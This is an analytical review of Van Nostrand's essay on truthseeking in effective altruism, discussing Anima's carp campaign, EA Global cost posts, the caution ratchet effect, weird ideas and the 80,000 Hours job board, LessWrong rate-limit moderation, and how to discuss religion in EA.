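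The calculations alone had not strongly convinced Anima's team either, it wrote, and its more experienced campaigners wanted to give them less weight. The team also considered that most retailers had already stopped selling live carp, that other groups were still working on the issue, and that its money might do more good elsewhere. Anima disbanded the carp team and paused the campaign indefinitely.

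Martin Smrek's group, Humánny pokrok, decided instead to continue its similar campaign in Slovakia. In its survey, only 3.3% of people said they would switch to salmon and 6.3% to trout. Because of Żurek's concerns, though, the group stopped confronting people about eating carp and concentrated on live transport and sale. This supports Van Nostrand's point better than her own summary does, because Anima shared its worry before it was sure, and another group could then check whether the same problem existed in its own country.

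Polls and models like these take much more work than criticism, as Brad West had pointed out, and Van Nostrand's essay reflects that imbalance. It gives detailed advice on challenging other people's claims, but she admits that she can offer only "categories of actions" for creating information.

### Who pays for openness

The downsides of sharing information usually fall on the person who shares it, while other people get most of the benefit. Van Nostrand thinks this holds whether the information is dull, embarrassing to the writer or damaging to someone else. People therefore share less than would be good for the community.

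Van Nostrand's example of dull information comes from Amy Labenz, who runs the events team at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Labenz told her that posts about the cost of the EA Global conferences take weeks to write, and that the team was putting less effort into them because they got little response. According to one such post, from 2023, recent conferences cost $2 million to $3.6 million each, or roughly $1,500 to $2,500 per person. The London event cost £1.95 million, of which about £1.27 million went to catering and the venue. For a conference in Boston, the team expected to pay $8 for a cup of tea.

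That post received 97 comments, and the team benefited from the discussion too. A father of two wrote that giving up a whole weekend could stop him from coming. The team replied that it had never explicitly asked people whether weekdays would suit them better, and would now like to. The team kept publishing such posts. In *Update on EA Global costs and 2024 CEA Events Team activities*, Ollie Rodriguez and Labenz later reported that the average cost per attendee had fallen from about $2,000 in 2023 to about $1,600 in 2024. That post received only three comments, so Labenz's complaint about low response may fit it better.

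Van Nostrand cites Adam Zerner's four posts about his failed start-up as an example of embarrassing information. Zerner had spent more than two years building software for poker players and had two paying users when he decided to stop. He had assumed there were hundreds of thousands of potential customers, but people in the industry eventually told him there were perhaps 5,000 to 10,000. He reckoned that asking them at the start would have taken a few hours.

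Van Nostrand describes some of the comments on Zerner's posts as "Monday morning quarterbacking" that picked on very normal founder problems. She got angry on his behalf, though she says he was not bothered. A LessWrong commenter disagreed, finding the comments mostly positive, and overwhelmingly so on the first post. The commenter is right. Many readers thanked Zerner, and one listed three lessons to apply to their own start-up. Some of the advice was blunt, and one reader told him he was "making a few major errors" about his customers, but he had asked for advice. One exchange also helped him directly. A reader asked how many people had tried to pay while a bug was blocking payments, and Zerner realised he should write again to the four or five who had.

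Van Nostrand may have been thinking of her own experience. Readers voted down her retrospective on the nutrition testing project, and she still remembered the downvotes a year later. Criticising other people can have worse consequences for the writer, because it angers them and worries bystanders. After she wrote about MAPLE, a Buddhist training centre in Vermont, a leader in her community told her the post made them nervous around her.

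Van Nostrand asks writers to spend slightly more time on retrospectives than feels justified, and readers to thank the writers and say what was useful, even years later. Austin Chen of Manifund, a charity funding platform, told her that his team's retrospectives often get no comments, but a donor or job applicant sometimes mentions one later as the reason for their interest. The number of comments is therefore a poor measure of a post's usefulness.

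Thanking people for speaking out will not help much when doing so could cost them a fortune. In May 2024, the month of Van Nostrand's essay, it became public that people leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. She assumes that some of them would have said more, and sooner, if OpenAI had not "ransomed their equity". She names nobody and admits that silence is hard to illustrate. Her assumption is reasonable given the money at stake, but it doesn't show how much went unsaid. Her advice about savings and severance fits this case better than her advice about gratitude.

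### How caution accumulates

People can also end up saying less than anyone wanted them to. In a story Van Nostrand made up, a grantmaker tells the fundraiser of an organisation she funds what her foundation would like. She is partly guessing and is afraid of her boss, so she makes the rules a little stricter. The fundraiser tightens them again because her message was imprecise. The chief executive tightens them further in case a manager says something embarrassing in public, and the manager, who can tell that the chief executive is nervous, does the same. By the time the rules reach an ordinary employee, they are stricter than anyone intended, which Van Nostrand calls a ratchet effect.

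Van Nostrand gives no numbers, but if each of the four people adds 20% to the restrictions they receive, the restrictions roughly double, to 2.07 times their original level. The margins compound because each person treats the rules they receive as the original ones. If Mike could see what the foundation had asked for and added his 20% to that, Emma would face only 1.2 times the original restrictions. Passing on the original wording, with any guesses marked as guesses, would remove most of the effect. Van Nostrand does not suggest this, but it is close to her rule that people should say when they are relying on someone else's judgment.

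The calculation assumes that everyone errs in the same direction. If Mike relaxed the rules by 20% instead, the result would be 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 0.8 = 1.38. But people in his position have good reason to be cautious, since a manager is more likely to get into trouble when someone makes an embarrassing remark than when someone withholds a useful one.

One LessWrong reader did not see how the story fit the rest of the section and asked whether Van Nostrand knew of any real cases. Nobody answered in the thread. Ruby, reviewing the essay later, was put off by the alphabetical names. The closest real parallel among Van Nostrand's examples is Anima, which weighed similar guesses about other people's reactions before it ended the carp campaign. The team expected many donors to reconsider their support and worried that other groups might see its open reasoning as hostile. It also thought that some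 grantmakers judge charities by budget and staff numbers because they have no time to ask charities for their reasons. Anima could easily have kept quiet because of these guesses, without any funder asking it to, but it published its reasoning.

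## Unusual ideas and unwelcome truths

Van Nostrand expects people who seek the truth to end up fairly often in positions that can look odd from outside, as when an animal charity stops defending carp for the sake of other fish. She calls an idea "weird" if it is far enough from the consensus description of reality, and gives two reasons for taking such ideas seriously.

Van Nostrand gives two reasons for considering unusual ideas. The first is that nobody has grounds to think today's consensus is entirely accurate, and anyone who does think so has no reason to join a group that prides itself on doing things differently. The second is that if a good idea fits what everyone already believes, someone is probably pursuing it as far as current technology allows, so one more person changes little. She admits that people might overlook an obvious use for a new technology, but thinks there are enough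 "weirdos" around to seize such chances early.

The second reason is overstated. Children still die of malaria even though almost everyone agrees they should not and bed nets are old technology, partly because nobody has paid for enough nets. The first reason is sound but proves less than it seems to, because if the consensus is wrong somewhere, the ideas outside it include some true ones and many false ones.

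### Shrimp and the job board

Van Nostrand thinks that work on the welfare of farmed shrimp began as a "stunning example of openness to weirdness". Within EA, supporting it still shows a willingness to consider strange ideas, but it no longer carries any risk because people there have got used to it. She says this happens to all good weird ideas, and she praises how quickly it happened to shrimp welfare. She thinks anyone who wants to practise being weird by supporting it should do so outside EA.

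Her negative example is the job board run by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good. She writes that she could defend any single inclusion or exclusion, but is certain the overall impression is "too normal". Nearly every job is one that a certain kind of liberal, ambitious parent would be happy to discuss at a dinner party, and most of the others are standard EA jobs. She takes the many left-leaning institutions and the near absence of conservative ones as a sign that good roles are missing. She would not be satisfied by reversing the ratio, or by an even split of prestigious political jobs that still left out the strange, low-status ones.

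Van Nostrand cannot name a missing job, so her case depends on the pattern in the listings, which has other possible explanations. Kush Kan, then the board's new product manager, explained on the EA Forum that 80,000 Hours lists roles partly for the good people can do in them and partly for the "career capital" they build for later. A well-known employer builds career capital partly because people recognize its name. Career capital explains the prestige of the listed employers better than their politics, since a job at a conservative institution can build it too. The board can also list only jobs that exist, and many weird projects have no employer yet.

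### Should people follow the experts?

A commenter on the EA Forum agreed with most of the essay but saw nothing wrong with the board. The commenter wrote that the idea that poor people should not die of preventable illnesses is popular because it is correct and has a lot of evidence behind it. Weirder ideas, the commenter argued, have less evidence and often depend on shaky assumptions or disputed moral views, so if one is unpopular, the most likely explanation is that it is wrong. In the commenter's view, agreeing with most of the experts in every field is an extremely hard strategy to beat for people who want to be right about as many things as possible. The commenter allowed that a contrarian might find an overlooked idea valuable enough to outweigh all the failures, but pointed out that the failures do harm.

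One reply was that no scientific field studies how best to help people. Its writer would defer to experts on questions that thousands of people spend their lives on, but thought no such group existed for deciding which jobs belong on the board. This is a good but incomplete answer. Van Nostrand herself favours relying on specialists within limits. Economists and epidemiologists study many of the facts that such a choice depends on, but they do not usually compare a career in malaria control with one in pandemic prevention. The reply is not evidence for her view, though, because a lack of experts does not show that the board has left out anything good.

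Another reader doubted that popularity and truth have much to do with each other. A third reader explained why that goes too far. Popular opinion probably tracks the truth at least slightly, and many people have had time to find the faults in a popular idea, whereas most weird ideas have had hardly any scrutiny. This partly supports the original objection, but it also means that when nobody has examined an idea, its unpopularity is weak evidence against it. Somebody else wrote that "new" is probably a lot of the reason why new ideas are unpopular. The objection treats ideas that experts have never heard of the same as ideas they have studied and rejected, though the rejected ones are much less likely to be right.

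In the remaining reply, the writer argued that modesty is self-defeating if people take it far enough. Most of the world is religious, and Einstein would never have challenged Newton if he had gone by how often cranks turn out to be wrong. The writer thought people should go by a view's popularity only when it comes from a group with reliable expertise whose arguments they don't know. After enough study, they should feel able to suggest something new. The point about religion doesn't answer the objector, who had recommended following majorities of experts, not of everyone. The point about study is more useful, since experts can improve on a consensus only if some of them depart from it.

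The objector wants to be right on average, while Van Nostrand wants to find good things that nobody is doing. Both could be correct, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 unpopular ideas are right, and that a group examines them all and accepts 80% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. It ends up with 40 good ideas and 95 bad ones. An outsider who calls its ideas mostly wrong is correct. But leaving aside the work of examining them, the group still does more good than harm if the benefit of a good idea is more than about 2.4 times the harm of a bad one (95 ÷ 40). That condition may be easy to meet if a bad idea only wastes a small grant, but much harder if it hurts people.

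If the group mistakenly accepted only 2% of the wrong ideas, it would end up with 19 bad ones instead of 95. Being open to weird ideas therefore does the most good in a group that is also good at rejecting the wrong ones. Van Nostrand says little about rejecting ideas in this part of her essay, though her advice on checking sources and getting results quickly would help the group do this.

### How much context does a fact need?

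Her readers also disagree about how much context to bring into a discussion. Decoupling means examining a question apart from its context, and contextualizing means insisting that context or implications be considered. Van Nostrand is unhappy with the usual definitions, so she caricatures how each side sees itself and the other.

Decouplers believe they isolate a question because it is efficient, but contextualizers suspect them of wanting to ignore any fact that would make them look bad or get in their way. Contextualizers believe the world is complicated and that more context makes information more useful and accurate. To decouplers, contextualizers who bring in more facts seem to be overwhelming everyone with detail until no progress is possible, and those who care about implications seem to be forbidding people to notice or say true things unless they like the implications.

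Van Nostrand thinks the right amount of context depends on the particular fact and on where people are discussing it. She does not accept "this would have bad implications" as an argument against a fact or a question. But she thinks it is good to add true information that would stop readers from drawing false conclusions, and that writers should give more context when the possible misunderstanding is worse. She also warns that demands for context can become infinite, and her only practical advice on the subject is "Get good."

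This at least narrows what a critic can reasonably ask for. The critic should be able to name the false conclusion and supply the fact that would prevent it. For example, readers of a post about vegans with deficiencies might wrongly conclude that no vegan can be healthy, and a sentence about supplements would help. If the critic instead fears that readers will correctly conclude that the diet takes planning, the writer has nothing to add. But any post can mislead people in many small ways, and Van Nostrand gives no rule for when a writer has done enough to prevent this.

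The phrase "bad implications" is also ambiguous. It can mean that something unpleasant follows from a fact, or that people may do harm when they hear it. Neither makes the fact false, but the second can be a reason not to announce it, at least for a consequentialist. Martín Soto had the second worry about the vegan nutrition posts. To answer him, Van Nostrand has to rely on her earlier argument that people who suppress the truth cannot see the damage they do.

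### Telling people no

Van Nostrand thinks people should often share facts that will hurt someone's feelings, though without hurting them more than necessary. She dislikes it when people deliberately upset others in ways that make it harder to think. This is one reason she hates the parable of the drowning child. People who use it ask whether you would ruin your clothes to save a child from a pond, and then why you do not give to distant strangers.

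Van Nostrand argues for telling people unwelcome truths because they make bad decisions when they trust a comforting falsehood. For example, many years ago the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) ran a grant programme and rejected a lot of applicants. It told them that the problem was a lack of money, not the quality of their projects, but it had spent less than it had planned to. CEA was dismayed when fewer people applied in the next round, but people were responding sensibly to what it had said.

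The Survival and Flourishing Fund once told Van Nostrand that she was outside a certain top percentage of applicants and so would get no further feedback. She writes that this was exactly the push she needed to give up a project she now thinks was not worthwhile. She also praises Eli Nathan of CEA for explaining firmly who gets into the EA Global conferences. She had planned to use one of his comments as a bad example, because CEA had been inconsistent about whether it was short of space, but she found the rest of the comment "skillfully harsh".

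These are anecdotes, and the number of applications can fall for many reasons. A blunt rejection can also make someone abandon a good project, since grantmakers sometimes misjudge projects. Still, the fund's letter gave her accurate information to weigh against other opinions, while CEA's applicants had to base their plans on something untrue.

### The rate-limit thread

Van Nostrand's favourite example of honesty in the face of sadness is an argument on LessWrong about rate limits, which restrict how often a user can post or comment. *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* explains that the site automatically imposes them on users whose contributions are heavily downvoted. In spring 2024 the moderators were also testing a rule that flagged anyone with about five downvotes from well-established users on unpopular comments. They reviewed these cases by hand and rate-limited about 60% of those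 users.

One of those people, Gerald Monroe, posted *What's with all the bans recently?* on 4 April 2024. He had looked through the records of more than a dozen limited users and thought almost all of them were trying to reason well. He complained that the moderators had punished him three times without showing him a comment he could learn from.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that he mostly judged how people's comments affected discussions on the site and paid little attention to whether they were trying. He told new users that they did "not by default have the right to be here" and that he owed them relatively little explanation. He had spent many hundreds of hours giving people individual feedback and was sad to find that it rarely improved their comments much, especially the second or third time.

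Van Nostrand, who had defended the limits, remembered everyone as clear and relevant, without meanness or attacks on anyone's character. That is a fair description of the moderators. One sympathetic user recalled being told in 2009 that their posts "kinda suck", and advised Monroe to study the site's founding essays closely, as they had done. They were glad they had, but said it had made them a bit less kind to people very different from themselves. The critics were rougher, and one compared the site's founder to "a bad L. Ron Hubbard", the founder of Scientology.

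The thread is a less convincing example of clarity. When Monroe said that nobody had warned him, Habryka quoted messages from a year earlier. In them, the moderators had told Monroe that most people did not seem to find his comments helpful enough, and that nearly 1,000 points from nearly 900 comments was not a great sign. Habryka thought this clearly meant that Monroe was more trouble to the site than he was worth. Monroe called what they wrote "astonishingly vague" and said he would have deactivated his account at once if anyone had told him that outright. The messages look fairly plain, and one criticised a specific habit in his arguments, but he had evidently not understood the moderators' overall judgement of him.

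Harsh honesty is also safer for moderators than for the people they moderate. One commenter reported being limited by the moderators after a similar thread a year earlier, and warned others to stay out of this one. Habryka wrote that he tries to judge how people reason and to be more lenient with those who disagree with him. Monroe's search supports Habryka's account a little. He had suspected that the moderators were punishing people who did not share their pessimism about AI, but found that plenty of the limited users did share it.

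Another limited user claimed to be "correct like Einstein was correct, stubbornly", and wrote that any sufficiently advanced idea looks like noise to people who do not understand it. The trouble with using Einstein as an argument against modesty is that anyone can make the same claim, so moderators need some other way to choose between unusual ideas. In an earlier notice, *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, they had asked how well newcomers should know the existing discussion of AI before joining in. Requiring such knowledge resembles the EA Forum reader's condition that people should study a subject before challenging its consensus, and at least does not depend on which conclusion they reach.

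### Religion and other charged subjects

On the EA Forum, a reader who liked the essay worried that people would use the advice about hurting feelings as an excuse to say provocative things that changed nobody's actions. The reader doubted that truthseeking was much use to EA outside the problems EA works on. On subjects such as religion and gender, the reader thought truthseeking could do net harm, because effective altruists have to work with people from many cultures. The reader preferred to keep quiet in public about a view unless it could change the movement's priorities and publishing it had broad support.

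A commenter named Will replied that the reader seemed to be using "truthseeking" to mean a certain kind of public debate, when most people use it to mean an attitude. Will thought effective altruists should have a truthseeking attitude to roughly everything, including the most heated political questions. But he thought arguing about those questions aloud in EA spaces was often unhelpful, unless they bore directly on the work or on the choice of causes.

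The reader agreed, but said the worry was also about the attitude. A devout Christian who cares about global health might feel alienated if EA required them to keep challenging their faith, and a stricter colleague might decide that they were not really an effective altruist. Yet such a person could persuade other Christians to do more good and help bed-net programmes go well in Christian communities. Another commenter answered that many believers think their faith is consistent with reason, and that the others could still seek the truth about everything else. The reader compared leaving a faith unexamined to taking up a hobby without checking that it was the best one. After someone objected that hobbies hardly involve truth claims, the reader conceded that the comparison was bad and pasted in a better one written by GPT. In this version, the Christian had to challenge their faith "publicly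 within the EA community", which Will had never asked for.

The hobby comparison also fails because religion can affect which causes people choose. In a book review, *Christians and effective altruism*, Ozy Brennan argues that if an all-good God governs the universe, many of EA's assumptions are probably mistaken. Brennan wants arguments on the EA Forum to be secular, but would like to see Christians work out their priorities rigorously from a Christian worldview. Some Christians in the movement already debate such questions openly. In 2025, the EA for Christians newsletter *Christ and Counterfactuals* published a joint article by two writers on whether EA is compatible with Christian love, and a guest piece on whether atheism inflates people's estimates of the risk of doom. The newsletter's writers chose this kind of debate, unlike the Christian in the example.

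Brennan has also described effective altruism as a shared truthseeking project. By Brennan's account, rationalists used to concentrate on improving their own thinking. After the replication crisis, when many published findings in psychology failed to hold up, they came to see truthseeking as something people do together, because people are bad at noticing their own biases but their friends notice them easily. If argument favours true beliefs, silencing people by means other than argument makes the whole group less accurate. Brennan uses this to defend supporters of shrimp welfare against people who want to expel them for putting off donors to bed nets. Expelling them would make sense if effective altruism existed only to raise money for known good causes, but its members are still trying to find out what the good causes are.

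Brennan points out that open argument can silence people too. If the first person to speak says that women are naturally worse at abstract thought, or that Christians believe in God because they cannot cope with the real world, the next speaker is unlikely to be a woman or a Christian. Losing what those people would have said can distort the group's conclusions. This is a better reason for restraint than the one the worried reader gave, because it is based on accuracy rather than usefulness or comfort. It does not settle particular cases, because silencing the first speaker also removes a view, and people who stay away rarely explain why.

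Will's distinction deals with much of the problem, because people can examine their faith or politics without debating them at every meeting. But if they do this entirely alone, their friends can't notice their mistakes, so his exception for questions that affect the work is important. The worried reader would also require broad support before anyone published a controversial view. Few unusual ideas have broad support at the start, and shrimp welfare could hardly have had it when the idea still seemed weird.
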